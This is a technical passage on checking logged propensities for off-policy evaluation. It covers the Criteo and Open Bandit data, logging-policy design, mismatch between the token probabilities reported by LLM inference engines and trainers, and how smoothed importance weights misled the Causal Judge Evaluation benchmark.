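Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same starting value, called the *seed*. Li and colleagues describe a way to use seeds to check logged probabilities, which they credit to Léon Bottou and others. The system sets a new seed for each decision and logs it with the action and the probabilities. An analyst can then repeat the draw with the logged seed and see whether the recorded probabilities lead to the recorded action.

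Suppose the agent pays a refund whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the refund probability. If the number is 0.07 and the true probability is 0.1, the agent pays. It would not have paid with the recorded probability of 0.05, so the record contradicts itself. A single contradiction proves that something is wrong, while the statistical tests have to allow for chance. The log of 1,000 requests would have about 50 contradictions. The log with 0.2 for every request would have about 200, although it passes all the other tests. But if the log recorded 0.001 when the true probability was 0.01, repeating the draws for 100 large-amount requests would reveal no contradiction 40% of the time.

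*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a service that stores every policy it trains and records which one made each decision. An analyst can therefore run the old policy on the old state to recompute its probabilities, including those of actions the agent didn't take, and compare them with the recorded ones. This works only if the policy gives the same probabilities each time it runs. The service also builds the seed for its random number generator from an identifier for the interaction and another for the application, so that two applications don't receive related random numbers.

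### Ads with one to six products

Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, published records of more than 103 million ad impressions from Criteo, an advertising company. Each ad had one to six slots for products, and the pool of candidates was at most about ten times the number of slots. The behavior policy drew the first product with probability proportional to its score, removed it from the pool and drew the next in the same way. The ad's propensity is these probabilities multiplied together, so it tends to shrink with every slot, as a trajectory's propensity does with every step.

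The last column of the table is for a target policy that fills the slots uniformly at random:

| Slots | Impressions in the dataset | Average inverse propensity | Largest inverse propensity | Average weight, with 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.3 million | 11.96 | 536,000 | 0.982 ± 0.012 |
| 2 | 35.5 million | 329 | 338 million | 0.931 ± 0.048 |
| 3 | 22.7 million | 18,700 | 32.3 billion | 0.860 ± 0.090 |
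| 4 | 6.9 million | 2.29 million | 9.78 trillion | 0.877 ± 0.389 |
| 5 | 3.0 million | 26.2 million | 2.03 trillion | 0.373 ± 0.115 |
| 6 | 14.0 million | 3.51 billion | 2.34 quadrillion | 0.506 ± 0.066 |

A complete and correct log can have a high average inverse propensity. The expected average is the number of different ads the policy could have shown, because each possible ad contributes its propensity times the reciprocal, which is 1. With 60 candidates for six slots, there are about 36 billion possible ads. The largest values are more worrying because, for four or more slots, they are so large relative to the number of impressions that Lefortier and colleagues think the usual confidence intervals are probably invalid.

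They could not run the arithmetic-mean and harmonic-mean tests because those tests need the same list of actions for every decision, and each impression had its own pool of products. Instead they checked whether the weights averaged 1, as they should for any target policy if the propensities are right and there is overlap. For the uniformly random target, the average was too low for every number of slots. Only the four-slot interval includes 1, because it is so wide.

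The average weight can be low even when the propensities are correct, because the log may lack the ads with the largest weights. Suppose half of the target policy's choices are rare ads that together make up one in 10 million of the behavior policy's impressions. The other half has the same mix of ads as the rest of the log. The rare ads then have a weight of 5 million, and the others 0.5. About 90% of logs with a million impressions contain no rare ad. Their average weight is 0.5, and their estimated standard error is zero because all their weights are equal. A log with one rare ad has an average weight of 5.5 and a standard error of 5.

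The results for four to six slots fit this explanation. The largest inverse propensity is almost five times as large for four slots as for five, so a few very large weights may have raised both the four-slot average and its uncertainty. The six-slot interval is much narrower, but its average is much further from 1. Errors in the recorded propensities could also lower the average, and the check cannot distinguish between the two causes.

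Lefortier and colleagues also tried target policies that act at random with probability ε and otherwise follow the behavior policy. The average weight of such a policy falls below 1 by ε times the fully random policy's shortfall. With six slots and ε = 1/16, the average is 0.969, which looks acceptable even though the weights account for only half of what the random part would do. The refund log's average weight of 0.99 similarly hid the gap for large amounts.

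A common correction is the *self-normalized estimate*, which divides the inverse-propensity estimate by the average weight. This makes little difference for one slot but a great deal for five or six (all figures are clicks per 10,000 impressions):

| Slots | Behavior policy | Random target, inverse-propensity estimate | Random target, self-normalized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
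| 2 | 52.6 | 39.6 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 141.1 | 90.3 | 103.0 |
| 5 | 126.0 | 58.6 | 157.3 |
| 6 | 90.6 | 48.2 | 95.2 |

For five slots, the inverse-propensity estimate implies that choosing products at random would more than halve the click rate, while the self-normalized estimate implies that the rate would rise by a quarter. The first in effect counts the missing ads as never clicked, and the second counts them as clicked at the weighted average rate of the ads in the log. If the missing actions are an agent's most dangerous ones, both estimates of harm will be too low. Lefortier and colleagues recommend reporting both estimates, and they restricted their own benchmark to ads with one slot.

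To save space, the dataset keeps all the clicked impressions but only a random 10% of the others, so each unclicked one has to count ten times. Agent logs may be sampled in a similar way. If the company kept all 29 harmful cases among the 1,000 customers without a receipt but only a tenth of the harmless ones, the apparent harm rate would rise from 2.9% to 23%. To correct for this, the analyst needs to know the share of records kept as well as the propensities.

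### Estimates compared with a live policy

Checking an estimate's accuracy requires running the target policy. Li and colleagues did this in the same week with a different rule for selecting spelling candidates. The offline estimates of its daily click rate were close to the live figures, and the differences were not statistically significant. For the search engine's main metric, which they keep confidential, they also tried a plain average over the records where the two rules agreed, without propensities, and it was much less accurate.

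Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, made a similar comparison possible with public data. For seven days in 2019, a Japanese fashion site assigned each impression at random to one of two policies. One chose items uniformly, and the other used Thompson sampling, which favors items that have done well but keeps trying others. Saito and colleagues used the second policy's log to estimate the first one's click rate, which was 0.35% in the campaign with all 80 items. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of that rate:

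| Method | 10,000 records | 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity estimate | 54% | 14% |
| Outcome model only | 23% | 29% |
| Doubly robust | 34% | 14% |
| Doubly robust with shrunken weights | 22% | 9% |

More data greatly improved the weighting methods but not the outcome model, probably because the outcome model's errors came from the model itself. Saito and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the amount of data, and that analysts need a reliable way to choose one without knowing the true answer.

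This was a fairly easy case for overlap because both policies could show every item. The page displayed three items at once, but Saito and colleagues treated each position as a separate decision, assuming that a click depends only on the item and its position. This reduced the number of actions per decision from about 493,000 ordered sets of three to 80. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail, since an attractive item can draw clicks away from its neighbors.

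The propensities were calculated afterwards by simulating many draws from the policy's saved settings. These estimates are less exact for rare actions. In 10,000 simulated draws, an action with a probability of 0.001 would appear about 10 times, give or take 3, so its weight could easily be off by 30%.

### Planning exploration before logging starts

A company that controls the behavior policy can choose how much to randomize. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe a tradeoff between reward and coverage when outcomes are either 0 or 1. The log should cover the actions that the target policy takes, but it should also favor actions with frequent rewards, because those rewards add most to the variance when their propensities are small. If the company knows the target policy and the reward rates, the most precise inverse-propensity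 estimate comes from a behavior policy with probabilities proportional to

target policy's probability × √(reward rate).

In the paper's example, one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the target policy takes the better action 90% of the time, the best behavior policy takes it 96% of the time. If the target policy takes it 10% of the time, the best behavior policy takes it 25% of the time. In both cases, running the best behavior policy gives a more precise estimate than running the target policy itself. If the target policy is deterministic, however, it is also the best behavior policy.

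For a recommendation system this is convenient, because the best behavior policy also earns at least as much reward as the target policy. But if the outcome is harm, the same formula favors the harmful actions. For the customers without a receipt, where the revised agent would pay 40% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Refund probability while logging | Harm rate while logging | Requests for a standard error of 1 percentage point | Extra harmful cases compared with the old agent |
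|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (old agent) | 2.9% | 3,170 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 1,570 | 30 |
| 0.4 (revised agent) | 8.6% | 790 | 45 |
| 0.75 (most precise) | 15.3% | 500 | 61 |

Collecting the most precise log would harm customers almost twice as often as running the agent under evaluation. If the company can wait for 3,170 requests, it needs no extra exploration. Douglas and colleagues mention earlier work on "safe" logging, which limits how far the average outcome may fall below a baseline policy's. A similar limit on the harm rate would make sense here.

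Large refunds need extra exploration because the old agent pays them with a probability of only 0.001. Raising this probability to 0.02 would add about two such refunds to the log of 10,000 requests, one of them to a fraudster. The standard error for the number of harmful large refunds would then be about 45, as large as the true number. A probability of 0.1 would reduce the standard error to about 20, but the agent would pay ten large refunds, five of them to fraudsters.

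Mean squared error, which Douglas and colleagues minimize, can even be lower when an action is left out. At a propensity of 0.001, the standard error for harmful large refunds is about 200. If the agent never paid them, the estimate would always be 0, which is off by only 45. Douglas and colleagues exclude such solutions from most of their theory because they provide no information about the target policy, and an estimate that is always zero would be useless to a company trying to measure harm.

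If the company knows neither the target policy nor the reward rates, uniform randomization gives the best protection against the worst case, but it can require far more records than other designs. Douglas and colleagues simulated a system with 10,000 actions and a target policy that chose among the ten best. Estimates from 1,000 records, with actions drawn from the ten with the best predicted rewards, were as accurate as estimates from 100,000 records with actions drawn uniformly from all 10,000.

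Another simulation, with 100,000 actions, compared ways of favoring promising actions. With 1,000 records, estimates from a log limited to about 180 actions had a mean squared error roughly 50 times lower than estimates from a log that used softmax, a common rule that gives every action some chance. But a different rule that also covered every action did nearly as well as the limited log, and practically as well with 100,000 records, so a precise estimate did not require deliberately excluding actions. These results also come from simulations in which the target policy favored much the same actions as the logging policy, whereas a revised agent may differ from the old one precisely in the actions that the old one rated as bad.

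The exploration can also come from a second log. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) shows that when an analyst pools several logs, only the combined log needs overlap. Suppose the company adds 2,000 requests handled by an agent that gives a large refund half the time. The pooled propensity of a large refund is then (10,000 × 0.001 + 2,000 × 0.5) / 12,000, or about 0.084, and its weight falls from 900 to about 11. The analyst has to use pooled propensities for every record, including those from the first log. Both logs also have to come from the same mix of requests, so 2,000 requests from the holiday season might not be suitable.

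## Experiments on whether recorded token probabilities are right

Search and advertising systems draw actions from a list, and a formula gives each action's probability. An agent built on a language model writes text instead, and the software that runs it can log a probability for each token. These probabilities may not be the ones an overlap plot needs, even though they look like recorded propensities.

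### One string and one action

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the text so far. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. vLLM, an *inference engine* (a program that runs a language model to generate text), can return the tokens it drew, log-probabilities at each position and the cumulative log-probability of the string. Logarithms help because the products soon become tiny. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of about 0.7 in a billion.

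That product is the propensity of one exact string. The company needs the propensity of an action, such as calling the refund tool, and many strings lead to the same call. Suppose that for a disputed request the agent first writes one of three short reasoning texts, then pays or escalates:

| Reasoning text | Old agent writes it | Old agent then pays | Text and refund, old agent | Text and refund, revised agent | Ratio |
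|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No receipt" | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 2 |
| "Small amount" | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.09 | 7.5 |
| "Loyal customer" | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.028 | 0.39 | 13.9 |
| Any of them | 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 10 |

The refund has a propensity of 0.05, but each string that ends in a refund has a propensity of at most 0.028. If the refund call's arguments can also appear in either order with equal probability, that maximum falls to 0.014. Real reasoning texts can run to hundreds of tokens, so nearly every string has a propensity close to zero. A count of extreme string propensities would flag the whole log, however good the overlap is.

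Mixing the two levels gives the wrong weight. Dividing the revised agent's refund probability of 0.5 by a string propensity of 0.014 gives about 36 instead of 10. Dividing the revised agent's probability of a string by the old agent's is valid, because these ratios, shown in the last column, average 10 over the old agent's refunds. But the individual ratios vary, which adds noise, and the noise grows with the length of the text.

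Working with actions avoids this noise, but it assumes that the wording affects the outcome only through the action. That assumption is reasonable for hidden reasoning that the agent discards, but it may be wrong for a message the customer reads or for reasoning that stays in the conversation and influences later steps.

The company can't add up the probabilities of every string that leads to a refund, but it can estimate the total by running the old agent again in the logged state, without carrying out any action. If it counts the refund calls in 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.007. If it instead computes the probability of the refund call after each generated reasoning text and averages those probabilities, the standard error in this example falls to about 0.0014. That probability has to include every wording of the call.

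### Temperature, top-k and top-p

A language model's direct output is a score for each token, called a *logit*. With logits z and a setting called the *temperature*, T, the probability of token i is

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Changing the temperature from 1 to T is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens to add up to 1.

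Suppose the next token decides what the agent does:

| Setting | Escalate | Ask for a receipt | Refund | Close the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.0044 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 0.999999 | 1.3 in a million | 4 in 100 million | 2 in 10 billion |
| Top-k with k = 3 | 0.909 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |

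At a temperature of 0.2 the agent is nearly *greedy*, meaning it almost always takes the most probable token. Refunds are still possible in theory, but the company should treat them as a structural gap. A histogram of logged propensities would again not show the gap.

Top-k and top-p sampling set some actions' probabilities to exactly zero, and which actions those are depends on the state. If the four raw probabilities were 0.85, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, top-p sampling at 0.95 would keep the refund. The company therefore can't use one list of blocked actions for every state, as it could for a fixed business rule.

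Truncation is especially damaging for string propensities. Suppose truncation removes an average of 1% of the probability at each position, and the revised agent is the same model as the old agent but without truncation. About 63% of the revised agent's 100-token strings would contain a token that the old agent could not have produced. Those strings would have zero propensity under the old agent, even if most of them end in an action it took routinely.

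nm-vllm's *Sampling Parameters*, the documentation of a variant of vLLM, lists defaults that leave the model's probabilities alone: a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1 and no top-k limit. Operators can change these settings for each request, so the log should store them with each decision.

### Raw and processed log-probabilities

Even when a log has the right tokens, their recorded probabilities may come from a different distribution than the one used to sample them. According to vLLM's *v1 guide*, the engine by default returns log-probabilities computed from the model's raw output, before temperature scaling and penalties such as those against repetition. vLLM's sampler code calls this default mode `raw_logprobs`. According to the description of a code change to vLLM, training may need the final values, which another mode, `processed_logprobs`, returns after applying temperature, top-k and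 top-p.

At a temperature of 0.5, a raw log has 0.03 for a refund whose true propensity is 0.0011. If the revised agent would issue the refund with probability 0.3, each logged refund gets a weight of 10 instead of about 271, so the estimated harm from refunds is too low by a factor of 27. For escalations, the log has 0.90 instead of 0.994, an error of only 10%.

Here, top-p sampling at 0.95 rules out a refund, but the raw log still lists its probability as 0.03. An overlap plot drawn from these values shows support where there is a structural gap. The arithmetic-mean test from the previous section would expose the error across 1,000 such states, where the logged probabilities give 30 expected refunds and the log contains none. Across 50 states, the expected number is only 1.5, so finding no refunds would not be surprising.

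Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the software has to report the distribution the token was actually drawn from. They also warn about *retokenization*. The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, so an analyst who has only the text may score a different sequence from the one the agent drew. Suppose the agent wrote "refund" as "ref" and "und", with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9. That sequence had a probability of 0.0009, but an analyst whose program treats "refund" as one token might get 0.04. Storing the token IDs prevents this error. The propensity of the action, however, includes the probabilities of both ways of splitting the word.

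### Two programs with the same parameters

The strongest evidence on whether token probabilities are accurate comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training software adjusts the model's parameters to make good answers more probable. A separate inference engine usually runs the model to produce the answers, and the training software then recomputes their probabilities. Both load the same parameters, so their probabilities should match.

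These experiments concern training, so applying their results to evaluation is an inference. But a company faces the same situation if one program ran the old agent and another later computes its propensities. The correct probabilities for the behavior policy are those from the engine that drew the tokens, provided that they account for the sampling settings.

The programs differ because computers round, and the rounded result depends on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) explain that different programs add numbers in different orders, and that the order within one program can depend on how many requests it handles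 together. Rerunning the old agent in the same engine may therefore not reproduce its probabilities exactly. If a logged random draw fell close to the boundary between two tokens, replaying it could select a different token from the one recorded, even if the record is correct.

Zhong and colleagues compared vLLM's log-probabilities for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with the trainer's in every training batch. The mean absolute difference was small, but the largest difference in a batch could be near 1.0, meaning one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

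In a solution that the larger Qwen3-8B wrote to a mathematics problem, vLLM and the trainer differed even on which token was most probable. After "The problem states", vLLM chose "that", while the trainer's most probable continuation was a colon followed by a line break, with a probability of about 0.56. For a greedy agent, this difference changes the propensity of "that" from 1 to 0. Temperatures between 0 and 1 also magnify differences between programs. If one program gives two tokens probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 and another gives them the reverse, the first token's odds differ by a factor of about 1.17. At a temperature of 0.2, that factor rises to about 2.2.

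To test whether such differences matter, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, an engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compared it with vLLM in otherwise similar training runs. They used an algorithm that makes only one update per batch, so outdated parameters could not explain any difference between the runs. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while the VeXact run reached 0.753. On separate validation problems, the vLLM run ended at 0.067 and the VeXact run at 0.534.

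The result is good evidence that small numerical differences can ruin a training run. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern with another algorithm, across three random seeds and with a Llama model. But training applies the error at every step, and the model changes in response. An evaluation uses each ratio once, so the collapse does not show how wrong an estimated harm rate would be. The measured differences in probability are more directly relevant to that question.

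Another experiment in the same work shows how an average can miss the problem. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps. Over the same period, two standard averages of the log ratio between the new and old policies stayed almost flat. One of them allows positive and negative values to cancel, but a more basic reason is that both averages used the trainer's probabilities for both policies, so neither measured the difference between the trainer and vLLM. Similarly, a company that recomputes all its propensities with one program could get consistent plots even though the agent ran on another.

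### Which models and tokens differ most

Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*. At each layer, a small router selects a few of many subnetworks, the experts, to process a token. Tiny rounding differences can change the selection, and the effect then spreads through later layers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared a mixture of experts, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, with Qwen1.5-14B, an ordinary *dense* model that has no router. At 6,000 positions in generated texts, they compared the log-probabilities that vLLM and a training program gave to the most probable tokens:

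| | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Differences above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Differences above 1 | 0.0001% | 1.52% |
| Largest difference | 1.00 | 10.47 |

A difference of 10.47 means the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 35,000. The two programs selected different experts in an average of 3.69 of the 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. At positions where they disagreed in seven or more layers, 18.5% of the differences were above 0.5.

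Routing is probably not the whole explanation. Even where the programs selected the same experts in every layer, 4.5% of the differences were above 0.5, far more than for the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that disagreements earlier in the text may still have an effect, but they had too few texts without any disagreement to test this. The two models also differ in size, so comparing this one pair can't isolate the effect of the architecture.

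Yu and colleagues also derive an identity that shows why rare tokens suffer most. Let p be the trainer's probability of a token, q the inference engine's, and ε the difference between their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)). Then

p/q − 1 = (1 − p) × (exp(ε) − 1).

For ε = 1, the factor on the right is about 1.72:

| Trainer's probability p | Ratio p/q when ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.72 |
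| 0.1 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 1.17 |
| 0.999 | 1.002 |

The same numerical disturbance can therefore nearly triple a small propensity while barely changing one near 1. In about 12 million sampled tokens from the mixture of experts, the typical size of ε varied by a factor of only 1.8 across nearly the whole range of probabilities, while the typical size of the log ratio varied by a factor of more than 300,000. The log ratio was typically 0.115, a difference of about 12% in probability, for tokens with a probability below 0.5, and one in 100,000 for those above 0.999.

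An average over all tokens mostly hides this, because 29% of the tokens had probabilities above 0.999 and almost no error. In an agent's text, most of these tokens may be punctuation or the fixed parts of a tool call, while the decision to pay might depend on a single uncertain token.

Rounding can also turn a probability just below 1 into exactly 1. In bf16, a 16-bit number format, every probability above about 0.998 becomes 1. The alternatives then seem to have a propensity of zero, so a practical gap looks structural. Storing the log-probability largely avoids this, because bf16 can represent −0.001 quite accurately. Yu and colleagues also compute their ratios from differences between log-probabilities, which stay finite when a probability rounds to 1.

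### Numerical discrepancy and policy lag

When the two programs also use different parameters, the ratio between their probabilities has two causes. Large training systems often keep generating text with old parameters while the trainer moves on. Li, Zhou and Lan split the log ratio exactly by inserting a third probability, which the trainer computes with the old parameters:

log(new, trainer / old, engine)

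= log(new, trainer / old, trainer) + log(old, trainer / old, engine).

They call the first term on the right the *policy lag* and the second the *numerical discrepancy*. Suppose the engine gave a token a probability of 0.05, the trainer gives it 0.06 with the same parameters, and the updated model gives it 0.12. The total ratio is 2.4, the product of a lag of 2 and a discrepancy of 1.2.

For an evaluation, the lag corresponds to the real difference between the old and revised agents, which belongs in the weight. The discrepancy comes from the software. If the revised agent will run on the same engine as the old one, the company should also use that engine to compute the revised agent's probabilities, so that the discrepancy is less likely to enter the weight.

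Li, Zhou and Lan trained small models on an arithmetic game for 40 steps. In some runs, the inference engine used 8-bit numbers to save memory. The numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token, or about 2%. Over long responses, the total difference in log-probability was about 8.9, so the two programs' probabilities for the same string differed by a factor of more than 7,000. A correction for the average error kept training stable, but it would not protect a company that used string probabilities in its weights.

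In other runs, the engine kept the initial parameters for all 40 steps, and the policy lag grew about a hundredfold. The trainer used importance ratios, capped at 2, to correct for the lag. Li, Zhou and Lan measured the distance between the trained model and one trained on fresh text, as a multiple of the usual distance between two models trained on fresh text. With Qwen3-1.7B, the distance was 1.4 at step 10. At step 11, the effective sample size of the lag ratios fell below half of the tokens, and the model began to drift away. The distance was 23.8 at step 20 and 152 at step 30. By the end, the model solved 0.5% of test problems, compared with 33.4% before training and 57.6% after training on fresh text.

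The problem looked much milder in the average log ratio, which was −0.15 at step 11. If the log ratios had followed a normal distribution, the effective sample size would have been about 74% at that step and would not have fallen below half until step 14. It fell below half sooner because a few tokens had very large ratios.

The timing fits the claim that importance weighting failed when the effective sample size became too low, but one half is not an established threshold. The distance reached only 4.5 by step 40 on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. It reached 6.2 in a single run with Qwen3-8B, and the model solved 51.0% of problems, compared with 55.3% with fresh text. Updating the engine whenever the effective sample size fell below one half greatly reduced the distance on Qwen3-1.7B, but updating also removes the lag, so other thresholds would probably have helped too. These effective sample sizes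 are also for single tokens. If the effective sample size were one half for each token, it would be about 0.1% for a string of ten independent tokens.

Li, Zhou and Lan also found a failure that no check on the old agent's states revealed. When they tested another correction without updating the engine, two of its three runs on Qwen3-1.7B fell below their starting accuracy. The new model still looked close to one trained on fresh text when compared on texts by the old model. The difference appeared only in texts the new model wrote itself, where about 90% of its divergence from the initial model came from tokens that the initial model gave a probability below 0.001. This gives the company a reason to let the revised agent write its own responses in a sandbox, as well as scoring the old agent's responses.

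### Plotting the log ratio against the log propensity

To look for such errors, the company can compute the old agent's propensities a second time, with the same parameters and sampling settings, and plot each logged token as a point. The horizontal position is the logarithm of the recorded propensity. The vertical position is

log(recomputed propensity / recorded propensity).

If the two computations agree, every point lies at zero. Different errors produce different patterns:

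| Error | Pattern |
|---|---|
| The log left out the temperature | The points follow a slope. At a temperature of 0.5, a token recorded at 0.03 lies near −3.3 and one recorded at 0.90 near 0.1. |
| The programs round differently | The points form a funnel, wide at low propensities and narrow near 1. |
| The programs select different experts | The funnel also has isolated points far from zero. |
| The log left out top-p truncation at 0.95 | There is almost no pattern. Kept tokens lie between 0 and 0.05, and removed tokens never appear in the log. |

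A linear histogram of the ratios would hide the isolated points, as a linear axis hid the large refunds earlier. The mean log ratio would also hide them, since it is only 0.001 if 10 of 10,000 tokens have a ratio of 2.7 and the rest have a ratio near 1. The mean ratio wouldn't reveal them either because, like any average weight, it should be close to 1 if the recorded values are right and there is overlap, however much the two programs differ.

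Yu and colleagues use a similar plot, with 1 − p on a logarithmic horizontal axis, which spreads out the tokens whose probabilities are near 1. They draw the median and the ranges that contain the middle 80% and 98% of the tokens. With 12 million tokens, even the wider range leaves out about 240,000, so the plot should also show the most extreme points individually.

The company should also plot the probabilities of whole actions, because small token errors in the same direction add up over a long string. It can also run the full evaluation with the old agent compared against itself, where every weight should be 1. In one benchmark, the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual sample size even though the two models were identical.

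A plot with every point at zero shows only that the two computations agree. If both leave out the temperature, the points still lie at zero but the weights are wrong. The company has to compare the probabilities with the actions the agent took to catch that error.

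## A language-model benchmark where good weight statistics misled

The benchmark above, in which comparing a model with itself gave an effective sample size of only 26%, comes from *Causal Judge Evaluation*. Eddie Landesberg and Manjari Narayan expected that better-behaved weights would make logged responses usable for comparing language models. They raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates still ranked the models no better than guessing.

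### Five policies and thirteen estimators

Landesberg and Narayan started with 5,000 opening messages from Chatbot Arena and dropped 39 because token probabilities were missing or invalid. Five policies answered the remaining 4,961:

- The behavior policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard instruction to be helpful.
- A copy used the same model and instruction with a different random seed.
- A changed prompt told the same model to imagine parallel universes and pick the answer that most improves the user's life.
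- A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, used the standard instruction.
- An unhelpful policy had instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

GPT-5 scored every response, and the benchmark treats its scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the truth. A cheaper judge, GPT-4.1 nano, also scored every response. The 13 estimators had all of GPT-4.1 nano's scores but, in most runs, only some of GPT-5's. The benchmark comprised 16,250 runs, with logs of 500 to about 5,000 prompts and 50 random seeds for each combination of settings. The main measure was the share of the ten pairs of policies that an estimator ranked correctly. All the runs draw on the same responses from the same five policies, so they are much weaker evidence about other models than the same number of independent runs would be.

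### How smoothing raised the effective sample size

The behavior model and the target model each score the same logged response token by token, a procedure called *teacher forcing*. The raw weight is the exponential of the difference between their total log-probabilities. Small differences per token add up over a whole response, so the raw weights in this log ranged from 10⁻¹³⁰ to 10².

Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights against the cheap judge's scores:

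1. Rescale the raw weights to average 1 and sort the responses by judge score.
2. Fit one curve that can only rise with the score and another that can only fall. Where the weights break the rule, the fit replaces neighboring weights with their average.
3. Mix the two curves with a constant weight of 1, choosing the mix that gives the estimate the lowest variance.
4. If the variance of the mixed weights is above 1, shrink them toward 1 until it is not.

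Suppose four responses, in order of judge score, have raw weights of 0, 4, 0 and 0. The rising curve gives 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, and the falling curve gives 2, 2, 0 and 0. The effective sample size increases from 1 to 3 for the rising curve, 2 for the falling curve and 4 for the constant. But the log still has only one response that the target policy could have written.

| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, smoothed weights |
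|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% |
| Changed prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% |

With the smoothed weights, the inverse-propensity estimate ranked 47.1% of pairs correctly. Placing the unhelpful policy last would have ranked four of the ten pairs correctly, and guessing the other six would have brought the accuracy to 70% on average. The estimate therefore did not reliably rank even a policy instructed to mislead users below the others. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 99% of the time, so they were wide, and their width was a better warning than the effective sample size.

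The most accurate method, which used no weights, adjusted the cheap judge's scores on fresh responses from each target policy to match GPT-5's, then averaged them. It ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly but overestimated the unhelpful policy's score by 0.31. Landesberg and Narayan detected this error by comparing a sample of the adjusted scores with GPT-5's. A company can use fresh responses from an agent in the same way, but only if no system carries out the agent's refunds.

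### Why smoothed weights no longer measure overlap

A high effective sample size limits how far weights can move an estimate. For weights that average 1,

|weighted average − plain average| ≤ SD(weights) × SD(scores),

where SD is the standard deviation. The unhelpful policy's smoothed effective sample size of 84.6% corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.43 for the weights. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.75, roughly the level of the other policies, also have a standard deviation of at most 0.43. The estimate for the unhelpful policy therefore can't fall below about 0.57, although the policy's true average is about 0.48.

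Smoothing cut the typical error from 0.160 to 0.025, but that figure leaves out the unhelpful policy, and the other target policies score close to the behavior policy. An estimator that always returned the log's average would probably also have had a small error, even though it would be useless for ranking policies.

The default variance limit in step 4 also keeps the effective sample size of the smoothed weights at or above 50% of the log, because that share equals 1 / (1 + variance). Landesberg and Narayan suggest a minimum of 30%, so the smoothed weights always meet it, whatever the log or target policy.

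Smoothing is justified if the judge's score captures everything about a response that matters for its quality. The estimate then needs only the ratio of how often the two policies earn each score, which equals the average raw weight at that score. The scores of two models can overlap well even if the models never write the same text.

But smoothing has to estimate those averages from the raw weights in the log. According to an appendix, smoothing raised the effective sample size for the changed prompt more than 3,000-fold on the 4,961 prompts. The smoothed size can't exceed 4,961, so the raw weights gave an effective sample size of less than two responses. The 0.6% in the table would be about 30 responses, and the two figures may differ because the table averages over shorter logs. Both are too small to support a reliable curve.

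The doubly robust estimates are also consistent with the idea that smoothing helped mainly by weakening the weights. They ranked 78.3% of pairs correctly with raw weights and 90.9% with smoothed weights. The comparable estimate from fresh responses, which used no weights, ranked 91.8% correctly.

### Target-typicality coverage

Landesberg and Narayan offer two explanations for the failure: wrong token probabilities and poor coverage, meaning that the old model rarely writes the kind of response the new model typically writes. They measure coverage with *target-typicality coverage*, which takes three steps:

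1. Have the target model score its own responses. A response's *surprisal* is minus its log-probability divided by its number of tokens, so a 100-token response with a log-probability of −60 has a surprisal of 0.6.
2. Find the surprisal that 90% of these responses do not exceed. All responses up to this limit form the target-typical region.
3. Have the target model score the logged responses. The coverage is the share of them inside the region.

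Coverage was 79.6% for the same model with a new seed, 49.4% for the changed prompt, 19.0% for the larger model and 25.6% for the unhelpful policy. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logged data when coverage is below 70%. They set this cutoff for logs of about 5,000 records and a smallest detectable difference of 0.02. They call it "operationally calibrated" but do not derive it.

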